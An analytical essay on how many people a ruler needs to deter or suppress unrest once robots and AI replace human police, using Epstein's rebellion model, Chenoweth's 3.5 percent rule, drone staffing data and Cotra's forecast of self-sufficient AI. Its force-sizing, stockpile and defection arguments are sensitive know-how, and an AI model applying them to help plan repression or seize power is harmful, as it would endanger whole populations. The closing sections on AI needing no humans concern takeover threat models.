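Israel's border with Gaza is a rare case in which a state relied on sensors, kept fewer soldiers, and then faced a large attack. The barrier, completed in 2021, was supposed to combine surveillance with robotics and autonomous systems. An investigation by the Israeli broadcaster N12 found that some of the promised technology never worked as intended, The Jerusalem Post reports. According to Ynetnews, the army's inquiry concluded that confidence in the barrier had led it to reduce troops along the border.

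On 7 October 2023 thousands of fighters from Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, crossed the border fence into Israel. The German broadcaster DW reports that they knocked out surveillance cameras, overpowered hundreds of soldiers and met little resistance for hours. The clearest staffing figures come from the inquiry into the base at Nahal Oz, half a mile from Gaza. The news agency JNS reports that the base held 162 soldiers that morning, of whom 90 were armed and 81 had combat training. One guard secured the perimeter. The attackers overran the base in just under two hours. Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that the watchtowers were empty and that it was a weekend, when a standing procedure allowed the army to send about half of its combat troops home.

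Hamas was an organised army attacking from outside, so the border was a harder test than most domestic protests would be. The garrison was thin partly because of the barrier, but also because commanders had decided that Hamas was a secondary threat. The Media Line's *IDF Review Outlines Chain of Failures on October 7* describes a final assessment that blamed breakdowns throughout the system.

The sensors could replace sentries who watch a fence, but not the soldiers who come when a sentry calls. The army reduced its troops as though it could do without both. Lookouts did notice unusual movements before the attack, so the main shortage was not in surveillance. Israel National News reports that their warnings reached the division's headquarters and the regional commanders, but nobody there interpreted them correctly.

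## Deterring unrest and suppressing it need different numbers

A force too small to defeat a population can still rule it, as long as most people expect to be punished for resisting and don't expect others to join them. The troops on the Gaza border were enough for quiet days, but thousands of attackers overran them by coming all at once. Police can be overwhelmed in the same way. At British India's proportions, the invented country has one policeman or watchman for every 272 inhabitants, and he could not stop a tenth of them if they acted together.

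A ruler therefore has to consider two force sizes. A deterrent force only has to keep expected punishment above the deterrence threshold, the level at which people who would like to resist stay at home. A force that must defeat the people who come out anyway needs enough suppression capacity for the largest crowds it could face at one time. An estimate of the minimal staff that is about right for a decade without unrest can therefore be far too low if mass protests break out, even for a week.

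### Epstein's model of rebellion

Joshua Epstein's *Modeling civil violence* (2002) describes the best-known model of how police numbers affect unrest. Simulated people and police officers move around a grid of 40 by 40 squares. At each step, every person decides whether to rebel or stay quiet, using four quantities:

- **Grievance** is G = H × (1 − L), where H is the person's hardship and L is the government's legitimacy, both between 0 and 1.
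- **Perceived arrest probability** is P = 1 − exp(−k × C/A), where C is the number of police officers in view and A is the number of active rebels in view. People count themselves among the rebels, so A is never zero.
- **Net risk** is N = R × P, where R is the person's aversion to risk, again between 0 and 1.
- **The threshold**, T, is 0.1 in Epstein's runs. A person rebels when G − N is greater than T.

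Epstein set k at 2.3 so that someone who rebelled alone in front of one officer would estimate the chance of arrest at about 90 percent.

A dock worker in the invented country has a hardship of 0.9 and a risk aversion of 0.5, and her government's legitimacy is 0.8. Her grievance is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18. Whether she protests then depends on how many officers and protesters she can see.

| | One officer per 10 protesters | One officer per 20 protesters |
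|---|---|---|
| Perceived arrest probability | 0.205 | 0.109 |
| Net risk | 0.103 | 0.054 |
| Grievance minus net risk | 0.077 | 0.126 |
| Decision (threshold 0.1) | Stays at home | Joins |

She changes her mind about protesting at about one officer per 13 protesters, where she estimates the chance of arrest at 16 percent. Fifty officers are enough to keep her at home when 500 people are protesting, but not when 1,000 are, even though her hardship and her opinion of the government are the same. Epstein observes that the first rioter must be very angry or nearly indifferent to risk, but the 4,000th can be much more ordinary.

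The result is very sensitive to legitimacy. If legitimacy fell from 0.8 to 0.7, keeping the dock worker at home would take one officer for every five or six protesters, more than twice as many officers as before. If it rose to 0.9, her grievance would be only 0.09 and she would stay at home without any police. A modest change in public opinion could therefore matter more to a ruler than doubling his force.

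At a legitimacy of 0.8, half of Epstein's simulated people would rebel if they faced no risk of arrest. His simulations still produced long calm periods, interrupted by sudden outbursts where rebels happened to gather and police were scarce. People with strong grievances stayed quiet while officers were near and rebelled when the officers left.

Epstein then reduced the number of officers step by step. Eventually, one small cut tipped the whole society into rebellion. When he instead lowered legitimacy gradually, no mass rebellion followed, because the police arrested the angriest people one at a time before others could join them. A ruler looking for the smallest possible staff could dismiss a few officers every year, see no change, and conclude that he still had too many, until another small cut set off a rebellion.

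The model cannot provide an actual headcount. Epstein did not try to measure hardship or legitimacy, his rebels have no leaders, and his officers never change sides. His runs with police also used one officer for every 9 to 18 people, which would mean roughly 3 to 5 million officers in the invented country. That is more than ten times as many officers per person as even Xinjiang had in 2017. *An agent-based model of urban insurgence* reports validating a successor to Epstein's model against crime data from 5,660 American cities. This gives the approach some support, though the data cover ordinary crime rather than rebellion.

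Longer prison terms have no deterrent effect in these runs. An earlier working paper by Epstein, Steinbruner and Parker (2001), also called *Modeling Civil Violence*, proposes an extension in which they do. If the maximum sentence were half a lifetime and people took full account of it, net risk would rise by half. The dock worker would then stay at home even with one officer per 20 protesters. In theory, a ruler who imposed longer sentences could therefore deter unrest with fewer police.

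### Safety in numbers

Mark Kleiman, who studied crime policy, doubts in *When Brute Force Fails* (2005) that severity works so well in practice. He argued that many offenders are impulsive and badly informed, so swift and predictable punishment usually deters them better than harsh punishment that comes late and almost at random. He also described the feedback that drives Epstein's model. When an enforcer can punish only so many people, more offences mean less punishment for each, which encourages still more offences.

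Kleiman and his colleague Beau Kilmer showed that this can produce two stable states. Kleiman explains their reasoning in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. A teacher with a well-behaved class can give her full attention to the one child who misbehaves, so the others learn not to try it. If the same children all misbehave at once, she is too busy to deal with any of them, and they learn they can get away with it.

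His numerical example has two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If Al alone breaks the rule, he loses $15 for certain. But if both break it, each has an even chance of punishment and expects to lose only $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying. Each man therefore wants to do whatever the other does. If Al moves first, he knows Bob will follow, so both break the rule.

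If the enforcer could punish two people, both would obey and he would never have to punish anyone. He can get the same result without any extra capacity by announcing that he will always punish Al first. Al then obeys, which leaves Bob as the only possible target, so Bob obeys too. In theory this works for any number of people, because nobody wants to be the first offender.

Suppression can require far more capacity to punish than deterrence. With the same costs, an enforcer who can punish one person could keep 1,000 people obedient indefinitely. But if all 1,000 were already breaking the rule and he punished them at random, he would need to be able to punish at least 667 before obeying became the cheaper choice. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) also finds that multiple equilibria arise naturally when an enforcer has to fix his resources in advance, so the result does not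 depend on the details of Kleiman's example.

This kind of deterrence is more fragile against revolt than against ordinary crime, because a protester escapes punishment if other protesters succeed in bringing down the government. Some people will also protest whatever the punishment, and one of them may be willing to go first. The enforcer also has to find the first offender, which is hard in a masked crowd. Better identification would help a ruler, because he could let the crowd go home and arrest its first members a day later.

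### Opposition that nobody can see

People who are afraid to protest also tend to hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in 1989. Each opponent of the government sees a quiet street and underestimates how many others feel the same way. Epstein draws on Kuran's account of the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. In all three countries, many people privately opposed the regime, but their opposition did not seem alarming because the regime looked strong. Kuran thought the regimes in France and Iran stopped looking invincible largely because they eased their repression.

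Once a few people show their opposition, others may follow very quickly. *Understanding the Dynamics of Violent Political Revolutions in an Agent-Based Framework* summarises an older theory by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in which each person joins a riot or strike once enough others have joined. Suppose that in a group of ten, the first person will protest alone, the second needs one companion, the third needs two, and so on. All ten end up protesting. If the second person needed two companions instead of one, only the first would protest. The groups differ only in what one person needs, which is too small a difference for an opinion poll to detect.

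The first protesters can come together by chance. Kuran describes Petrograd in February 1917, when people were queuing for food, 20,000 locked-out workers were in the streets, off-duty soldiers were looking for distraction, and women were leaving their factories to march. These groups merged into a crowd that, in his account, brought down the Romanov dynasty within four days. The crowd had help from the city's garrison, which mutinied and joined it.

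A ruler facing hidden opposition cannot calculate how large his deterrent has to be. Years of calm could mean that he has ten times the police he needs, or that one bad food shortage would set off a revolt. AI might reduce this uncertainty by estimating how many people are discontented, which is easier than finding a rare plotter because it requires only a sample and errors about individuals partly cancel out. But people who know that software reads their messages will misrepresent their views in those messages too.

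### The 3.5 percent rule

The most widely cited figure for how many protesters a government can withstand comes from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan built a database of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. In 2013 Chenoweth reported that no government in the data had survived a challenge in which 3.5 percent of the population took part at the peak. In the invented country, that would be 1.75 million people.

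Later work found exceptions to the 3.5 percent rule in both directions. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, reports that an uprising in Bahrain failed between 2011 and 2014 although more than 6 percent of the population had joined it. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) adds Brunei as another failure. Chenoweth, Hocking and Marks (2022), in *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy*, mention Iraq in 1991, where over 8 percent reportedly protested without success, and Mongolia in 1989 and 1990, where less than 1 percent was enough. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent. Chenoweth now calls the rule a tendency rather than a law, and thinks organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter about as much as size.

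Protest has also become less effective. Harvard Magazine reports that the success rate of civil resistance fell from 65 percent in the 1990s to below 34 percent since 2010. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90 percent of mass movements for democracy have been defeated since 2010. The two figures presumably cover different sets of movements.

Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time*, used data from 1900 to 2019 to test whether such a decline could be due to chance. They found that mass mobilisation made a transition to democracy more likely only between the early 1980s and the mid-2010s. It made the removal of a leader more likely for most of the twentieth century, but they detected no such effect after 2010. Their data end before protesters forced out the leaders of Bangladesh and Nepal, so the decline may not be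 permanent.

Chenoweth thinks the most important reason for the decline is that fewer of a regime's supporters defect, especially in the security forces. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on a crowd, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in it. Governments have since trained their forces to resist sympathy for protesters and purged officers whose loyalty they doubted. Some have borrowed foreign troops, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia.

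Large crowds mostly won because officers, soldiers or businessmen stopped cooperating with the ruler, so the 3.5 percent figure does not measure how many people the police could physically defeat. A robot would not refuse orders because it had relatives in the crowd. The figure of 1.75 million is therefore useful as the size of a very large revolt, but there is no reason to think that a robot force would collapse on meeting it.

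### Two force sizes for one country

Suppose the invented country has 200 towns and cities, and one officer for every 10 protesters is enough both to deter people like the dock worker and to break up a crowd. Real crowds differ too much for any single ratio to be reliable, but using the same ratio for both tasks shows how much the number of officers needed depends on the task.

In a quiet year, the police have to deal with gatherings before they grow. If up to 20 towns might each have a gathering of 500 people at once, the police need 50 officers in each, or 1,000 in total. Filling each post around the clock takes five employees, so the force needs 5,000. That is enough only if the officers can reach any town in time. Otherwise, each of the 200 towns needs its own 50 officers, and the force grows to 50,000.

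A revolt by 1.75 million people in 20 cities at once would put 87,500 protesters in each. The ruler would need 175,000 officers in the streets. Even if he cancelled all leave and used 12-hour shifts, which would reduce the staff per post to two, he would need 350,000 employees.

| Task | Officers in the streets at once | Officers employed |
|---|---|---|
| Deter, with a reserve that can reach any town in time | 1,000 | 5,000 |
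| Deter, with a separate reserve in each town | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Suppress the 20 cities one after another | 8,750 | 17,500 |
| Suppress the 20 cities at the same time | 175,000 | 350,000 |

The largest force is 70 times the size of the smallest. Timing alone accounts for a factor of 20, because officers who have cleared one city can move on to the next only if that city has not yet risen.

At British India's proportions, the country would have 184,000 police and watchmen, a number between these extremes. If they all worked 12-hour shifts in the streets, 92,000 would be on duty at any time, or one for every 19 protesters in a crowd of 1.75 million. The dock worker would join that protest, but in most years she would never face the choice, because the same force could easily disperse the first few hundred protesters.

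Deterrence could also fail in one place long before it failed nationally. If the 92,000 officers were spread evenly over the 20 cities, each city would have 4,600, and a crowd of about 61,000 in any one city, or 0.12 percent of the country's population, would be enough for the dock worker to join. Lemos (2016) extended Epstein's model so that people stop perceiving any risk once the ratio of deterrence to support from others falls below a critical level. If real crowds behave like this, the police would have even less time to bring in reinforcements.

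The ruler might be able to let people demonstrate while his forces guard only ministries, power stations and broadcasters, which would take far fewer officers than clearing every square. But none of these forces could break a general strike by dispersing crowds, because strikers can stay at home. Harvard Magazine reports that strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more than huge demonstrations do.

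### How machines change the two numbers

Machines that cannot defect would mainly reduce the force needed for suppression. In the model by Chenoweth and colleagues, a police officer changes sides when protesters make up a large enough share of the people nearby. A growing crowd therefore shrinks the force opposing it, and no fixed reserve of human officers can fully protect a ruler against that. Robots would end this feedback. But the resistance in the model wins when enough of the regime's "pillars" defect. These are the political, business and social elites whose cooperation the regime needs, and robot police would not stop them from changing sides.

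Machines that shoot without hesitation could also make matters worse for the ruler. Each time the police kill a protester in the same model, legitimacy falls by 1 percent of its current value. After ten deaths, a legitimacy of 0.8 would be about 0.72. In Epstein's formula, the ruler would then need one officer for every six or seven protesters to keep the dock worker at home, instead of one for every 13. The 1 percent is an assumption, and a death among at most 1,600 simulated people isn't equivalent to one in a country of 50 million, but the example shows how a more violent force could need to be larger. Human officers who refuse to shoot sometimes spare a government this loss of legitimacy.

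Speed helps most with deterrence. If drones could reach any of the 200 towns within minutes, the ruler could rely on the shared reserve of 5,000 instead of the 50,000 stationed locally. Speed is much less useful when every city rises at once, because there is nowhere to move drones from.

A state can also store machines for years without paying wages, which makes it much easier to keep a force large enough for suppression. If one machine could do the work of one officer, replacing the 175,000 officers needed in the streets would take 3,500 operators at 100 machines each, or 35,000 at 10 each, again with two people per post. The lower ratio is the safer assumption during unrest, when many machines need an operator's attention at once. Even 35,000 operators would be a tenth of the 350,000 officers they would replace, though the state would also need mechanics and technicians.

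The savings depend on the machines working when the ruler needs them. If every human officer misses one day in a hundred, about 1 percent of the force is absent on any given day, which has little effect. If a shared software fault or jammed radio link disables every machine on one day in a hundred, the average is the same, but the country has no police on three or four days a year. In Kleiman's account, a temporary increase in enforcement can tip people into lasting obedience. A temporary collapse could presumably tip them the other way, and by the time the machines worked again, the crowd might be too large to handle. A ruler could reduce this danger by buying machines of several designs or keeping a human reserve, but both would add staff.

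A machine force could lose its deterrent effect without losing any machines. Tyler (2024), a social psychologist, explains that people respond to how likely they think punishment is, whatever the true likelihood. Suppose the dock worker sees one robot per 10 protesters and stays at home. Then a video of protesters disabling several robots convinces her that half the robots don't work. She now believes there is only one working robot per 20 protesters, so she joins the protest.

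Such a video would probably do more damage to a robot force than to a human one. A robot that stops when somebody covers its sensors reveals a weakness that thousands of identical robots may share, while an officer who runs away reveals little about his colleagues. Before any such failure, people who have never seen the robots tested may overestimate them, which would give the ruler a reason to show them in parades and avoid using them.

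### Protest under digital surveillance

China is the best available test of whether surveillance technology deters people from protesting. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, report that recorded incidents of dissent have kept rising there as digital control has deepened. Their examples include disputes over land, unpaid wages, pollution and local corruption, and the white paper protests of 2022, in which protesters directly criticised the central leadership despite heavy censorship. In their view, surveillance makes protests harder to organise but does not remove people's reasons for protesting.

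Surveillance technology can deter some protests even while the total rises, if grievances are growing faster than deterrence. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent, and Beraja and colleagues found that places with more police AI had less unrest when the weather favoured protest. Many of the recorded protests also concern a single employer or local government. A worker who demands his wages may correctly expect the state to tolerate him, so his protest is little evidence of whether he would dare to join a revolt.

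Carrozza and colleagues also suggest that people who know the state is watching and censoring them may trust it less, and that lower trust goes with more protest. In Epstein's terms, surveillance would then both raise the risk of arrest and lower legitimacy. If legitimacy fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the perceived chance of arrest would have to rise from 16 to 34 percent to keep the dock worker at home. Nobody has measured the two effects together, so it isn't clear which is larger in China.

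They expect the technology to help new autocrats more than established ones. China added its cameras and software to an existing dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. A government without such a network can now buy part of the capability as a package. Steven Feldstein and Shreya Joshi likewise report in their introduction to the Carnegie collection that digital repression rose between 2021 and 2025, and that falling costs have made AI affordable for states with less capacity.

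There is less evidence that AI helps organisers. Feldstein and Joshi cite young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh who used smartphones and social media to mobilise anger over nepotism and drive their leaders from office. These cases show that crowds can still win, but the tools they used are older than the AI systems of 2026. Chenoweth's group at Harvard has been studying whether AI could help movements gather intelligence, plan, and find weak points among a regime's allies.

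That last use could matter more than bigger crowds. Chenoweth and colleagues checked their model against 110 nonviolent campaigns between 1945 and 2014, and used it to compare strategies. Small and medium-sized movements did better when they concentrated on the pillars least loyal to the regime than when they relied on rapid growth. To do this, they needed to know who was wavering, which AI might help them find out. The model leaves out anything the regime might do to prevent defections, and a ruler could use AI to look for the same people first.

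## People needed for maintenance, industry and energy

Even if armed robots replace soldiers who might sympathise with a crowd, people still have to charge, load, repair and transport the robots. Software that decides when to shoot replaces only the people who used to make that decision. Military drones are the best guide to how many other people are needed, because the US Air Force has staffed them in large numbers for more than twenty years.

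### The people behind a drone

Participants in the forum debate about killer robots argued over staffing figures for military aircraft: about 168 people to keep one Predator, an armed American drone, in the air for 24 hours, 180 for the larger Reaper, and fewer than 100 for a mission by an F-16 fighter. By these figures, the drones need more people than the piloted fighter.

The Predator and F-16 figures appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), which cites the Air Force for the figure of 168. That number probably comes from General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force's chief of staff. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Looking for 65 in 2013*, he first put the requirement at about 140 people and soon after told Congress it was around 170. He was counting operators, maintainers and the analysts who study what the drone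 records.

The comparison is between a full day of Predator flying and a single F-16 mission. The Predator needs 168 people for 24 hours of daily coverage, or 7 per hour. If an F-16 needs 90 people for a three-hour mission, that is 30 per hour, and it would have to fly for about 13 hours with the same 90 people to match the Predator. But the hourly figure overstates the F-16's staffing, because the same ground crew can launch it again later in the day. Covering 24 hours with eight such missions would take between 90 and 720 people, and the published figures are not detailed enough to narrow that range.

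CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 study from a Washington research institute, finds that a Predator drone costs about as much in personnel as an F-16 fighter, and a Reaper drone about as much as the more advanced F-22. The drones are considerably cheaper per flying hour. At its peak, the Reaper flew almost 1,500 hours a year per aircraft, while crewed surveillance aircraft typically flew 400 to 800. General Atomics, which makes both drones, helped to fund the study, but CBO's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, from the budget office of the US Congress, also finds that drones generally have lower recurring costs per flying hour. This advantage may shrink once the price of the aircraft is included.

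The 168 also includes analysts, whom CSIS leaves out because a crewed aircraft with the same cameras would give them just as much video to watch. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015) cites a general's presentation that put the number of video analysts at 30 per patrol in 2010, and The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) gives the same figure for the video crew. Without analysts, a typical round-the-clock patrol by Predators or Reapers takes four aircraft and 108 people, 49 at a control centre and 59 at an airfield near the fighting. That is close to the figure for an F-16 mission, so moving the pilot to the ground seems to have made little difference to the number of staff.

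CSIS also lists how many of the 108 people fly the aircraft or point its sensors, which makes it possible to estimate how many fewer people full autonomy would require.

| What software takes over | People left per patrol |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 108 |
| Take-off and landing | 102 |
| All flying and all work with the sensors | 82 |
| Everything else in the control centre as well | 53 |

A Reaper that chose its own targets would therefore still need about three quarters of its staff. Even if the control centre were empty, nearly half the staff would still be needed, almost all of them maintainers at the airfield. The US Army was already using automatic take-off and landing on its own version of the Predator when CSIS wrote.

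The control centre employs ten pilots for every pilot's seat, twice the five people per post assumed for police operators. The ten allow for leave, days off, administrative duties and professional education (Norton 2016, *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*). A ruler could cut some of this, but the Air Force's experience suggests that he would then struggle to fill the posts. CSIS describes drone units in such constant demand that they had little time for training or leave, and in 2019 a fifth of the pilot posts were vacant.

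Official headcounts can also omit contractors. The Los Angeles Times reported that at least a dozen companies supplied staff for American drone operations, and that the operations would have stopped without them. A civilian employee of one contractor, who was not included in any count of military personnel, led the team that watched the video before a 2010 airstrike killed at least 15 Afghans.

### Large fleets and small drones

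In May 2026 the Air Force still kept 56 Reaper patrols flying around the clock, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026). At 108 people per patrol, they would need about 6,000 people, plus analysts. The fleet had shrunk to roughly 135 Reapers, or 2.4 per patrol instead of four. Losing aircraft does not reduce the number of operators needed, because each patrol requires the same crew however few aircraft are in reserve. It may even add work for the mechanics, who have to get each remaining aircraft flying again sooner.

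Small drones, by contrast, seem to need almost no dedicated staff for the short flights that ground units use them for. Norton reports that the Air Force treats flying them as a secondary duty, so an airman who guards a base can also operate one. Ground units do not use them to watch a place all day, so this level of staffing may not be enough for that.

Suppose a small drone in the invented country flies for 30 minutes on one battery, and changing the battery takes five minutes. Keeping one drone in the air all day takes 48 changes, or four hours of work. Keeping 10,000 in the air all year would require about 8,100 people working only on battery changes. Charging stations that swapped the batteries automatically would remove most of these jobs, but the ruler would need people to maintain the stations.

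### How many mechanics a robot police force needs

The number of mechanics depends mainly on how many hours of upkeep a machine needs for each hour it works. The Reaper and Predator drones need a lot. Carlisle (2016), then head of the Air Force's combat command, told the Senate that they flew 60 patrols a day, each lasting up to 22 hours. According to CSIS, the two fleets flew 385,000 hours in the 2017 fiscal year. If 60 patrols employed 108 people each, and each person worked 1,800 hours a year, every hour in the air took about 30 hours of work on the ground. More than half of the staff were maintainers, so upkeep took at least 15 of those hours.

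The invented country has 100,000 machines working day and night. The table gives the number of technicians at different levels of upkeep.

| Upkeep per machine | Technicians employed |
|---|---|
| 15 hours for every working hour, like the large drones | 7,300,000 |
| 1 hour for every 10 working hours | 48,700 |
| 1 hour for every 100 working hours | 4,870 |
| 1 hour for every 1,000 working hours | 487 |

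No ruler could sustain the first of these, so a robot police force of this size is possible only if the machines are far easier to maintain than a large drone. A wheeled patrol robot could plausibly be that easy to maintain, because it can stop when something breaks, whereas an aircraft would crash. But even at one hour of maintenance in a hundred, the country would need about as many technicians as operators, of whom it would need 5,000 at 100 machines each. Making the machines more independent would then save few people unless it also made them more reliable.

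CSIS suggests that software that predicts failures could reduce maintenance, and that robots might do some routine servicing if engineers designed the machines for it. More modestly, Nussbaum (2015), in *Changing the Tooth-to-Tail Ratio Using Robotics and Automation to Beat Sequestration*, imagines automated trucks that bring tools and parts to aircraft mechanics. A maintenance supervisor told her that ending mechanics' trips to fetch these could raise productivity by 15 to 20 percent. In the invented country, that would reduce the number of technicians needed from 4,870 to between 4,060 and 4,230.

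The ruler could also replace broken machines instead of repairing them. The Air Force wants a cheaper, more expendable successor to the Reaper, and a police force could likewise buy disposable robots. This would require fewer mechanics but more factory workers, and whether the total fell would depend on how much labour it took to build each robot.

Mechanics need support staff too. Nussbaum, an Air Force captain, estimates that about 287,000 people on active duty supported 20,300 who fought, or 14 for each fighter. Her figure for the whole force, including reserves and the National Guard, is 45 to one, but her headcounts give about 16. Including civilian employees would raise that to 21, and contractors would raise it further. The supporting jobs include mowing airfields, cleaning buildings and collecting rubbish. CBO's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2016) likewise counts separately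 the people in a combat unit, those in units that support it, and its share of administrative staff. Most of a drone patrol's 108 people are in the combat unit itself.

An air force with bases around the world needs more support than a police force at home, so none of these ratios applies directly to a police force. They still suggest that a ruler who counted only operators and mechanics would leave out many support staff, such as cooks, drivers and storekeepers.

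### Power stations, data centres and factories

The machines also need electricity, computing and spare parts, and nobody seems to have counted all the people who supply these. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra says she would like somebody to map the whole chain of AI production, including which jobs are done by people and which by machines. She guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who disagrees with her about much else, accepts this estimate.

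The crews at individual sites can be small. The following numbers for the invented country are assumptions and include five employees for each post that needs someone day and night.

| Site | Posts filled day and night | Other workers | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Gas-fired power station | 6 | 30 | 60 |
| Highly automated factory | 20 | 200 | 300 |

Two of each, in case one failed, would employ 920 people. If the 100,000 machines and the data centres together used 100 megawatts, one modest power station could supply them.

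These crews are only the end of the chain, however. The power station burns gas that other people extract and pipe to it. It also needs specialists who overhaul turbines, and those specialists need trucks, tools and food. Suppose that every job in the chain requires a fraction *u* of another job further up, which in turn requires the same fraction, and so on:

Total jobs = direct jobs × (1 + *u* + *u*² + …) = direct jobs ÷ (1 − *u*)

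With 920 direct jobs, the total is 1,840 if *u* is 0.5 and 9,200 if *u* is 0.9. Automation at the top of the chain can therefore reduce the total as much as automation inside the apparatus. Part of this reduction needs no further automation, because mechanics who are replaced by machines no longer have to be fed, housed and transported.

The formula works only if labour can shrink in proportion to what the ruler uses, which is roughly true of gas but not of chips. A country that needs 100,000 advanced chips a year still needs the designers, the machines and most of the specialists that a factory making many millions would need. Dividing the industry's workforce by the ruler's share of its output would therefore greatly overstate his self-reliance.

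The people who supply electricity are also difficult to count, because most of them would be working even without the apparatus. If the invented country's electricity industry employs 40,000 people and the apparatus uses 0.5 percent of the power, its proportional share of the workforce is 200 people. With a dedicated power station, the ruler might depend on a crew of 60, plus whoever supplied the gas. If he relied on the public grid, a strike by all 40,000 could turn off his machines. Each of these numbers measures something different, so an estimate of the minimal staff has to specify which it uses. Adding the 40,000 to the ruler's staff would be misleading, since they mainly supply homes and hospitals, but he depends on them unless he builds his own supply.

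### How long a stockpile lasts

Someone who only wants to seize power can ignore nearly all of this, because he just needs charged batteries, full fuel tanks and machines that work for a few days. The table shows how many of the invented country's 100,000 machines would still be working if they all ran day and night without repairs. It assumes breakdowns occur at random at a constant average rate.

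| Time without repairs | One breakdown per 1,000 working hours | One breakdown per 10,000 working hours |
|---|---|---|
| A week | 84,500 | 98,300 |
| A month | 48,700 | 93,100 |
| A year | 16 | 41,600 |
| Ten years | 0 | 16 |

Without mechanics, even the less reliable machines would keep working for a week and might be enough to intimidate a city for a month, but hardly any would be left after a year. The more reliable machines would last about ten times as long, which is enough for almost any coup but far too short for a decade of rule.

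A ruler could postpone the need for repair workers by stockpiling spare machines. If each machine broke down once per 10,000 hours on average, keeping 100,000 machines running without repairs would take about 88,000 spares for one year and 876,000 for ten. But batteries and seals deteriorate in storage, and over ten years the opposition could learn the weaknesses of an unchanged design.

The second problem already affects defences against drones. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that equipment to protect one military installation would cost $74 million to buy and install, plus $5 million a year to support and repair. The equipment would last about four to five years, and replacing it would be particularly important if the threat kept evolving. A ruler who protected 100 ministries, depots and power stations this way would spend $7.4 billion at the start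 and have to buy everything again at least once in a decade. The engineers who designed the replacements would have to know which drones his opponents were using by then.

### Buying the machines abroad

A ruler can reduce the number of workers needed in his own country by importing machines. Suppose the invented country's robots last five years, so it replaces 20,000 a year, and that making each one and its parts takes 500 hours of work. That is 10 million hours a year, or about 5,600 full-time workers. If the robots are imported, these workers don't appear in the country's statistics, but they are still needed, and their government may oppose the ruler.

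The ruler also has to pay for imported robots. At $30,000 each, importing 20,000 a year costs $600 million. If an export worker brings in $30,000 a year, 20,000 people at home would be needed to earn that, more than three times as many as make the robots. An oil exporter might need only a few hundred workers to earn the same amount. Oil therefore lets a ruler depend on fewer workers, as well as freeing him from depending on taxpayers.

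Imports are still the easiest way to reduce the number of people in the country who have to cooperate, because the exporters need not know or care what their work supports. The alternative is to make everything at home, which for advanced chips would mean reproducing an industry now concentrated in Taiwan.

### Self-sufficient AI

The ruler could do without all of these people only if machines ran the whole chain. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a milestone that fits this case, a "self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

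Cotra writes that to avoid shutting down, the AI systems would have to operate robots that repaired and eventually replaced their power supply, chips and buildings. To grow, Cotra adds, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Later they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

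Cotra thinks this milestone might be reached within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not will be within ten. It depends on what people have handed over to machines as well as on what AI can do. If people still maintained the power stations and then died, capable AI might not be able to build enough robots in time to keep the grid running. Cotra doesn't expect the handover to cause much delay, because AI companies and chipmakers have strong reasons to automate as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back by more than a couple of years.

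Cotra's milestone is stricter than a ruler needs, because his machines only have to keep working, not multiply, and he still has people who can do the odd jobs that robots can't. But Cotra's AI population could use mines and factories all over the world, while a ruler controls one country and has to trade for what it lacks. He might therefore manage with far less automation than Cotra describes, unless he can't trade, in which case he might need nearly all of it.

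### The disagreement about timing

Lee gives self-sufficiency less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. Lee and Cotra disagree less about software than these numbers suggest. Cotra says Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, and most of Lee's doubts are about its physical abilities.

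He thinks human hands are far better than robot hands at delicate work, such as picking something up without crushing it. He also worries about wear. A robot that needs a worn elbow motor repaired at the factory every week would not be worth using, while a human body can work for decades. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their software than their hardware, as she believes self-driving cars were. If she is right, better software should make existing robots much more useful.

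AI software improved faster than Cotra expected in early 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that her January predictions were already starting to come true in March, and that she published an article admitting she had underestimated AI again. This is good evidence that software won't be the obstacle for long, but much weaker evidence about physical parts such as elbows, where Lee expects the delay.

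Lee's best example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. Six years before the interview, he thought the robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but they still aren't, although he knows of no major technical breakthrough they needed. He suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits slowed them down. The interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that the financial case for automating chip production is much stronger. Starship may therefore be a poor guide to the industries that matter most here.

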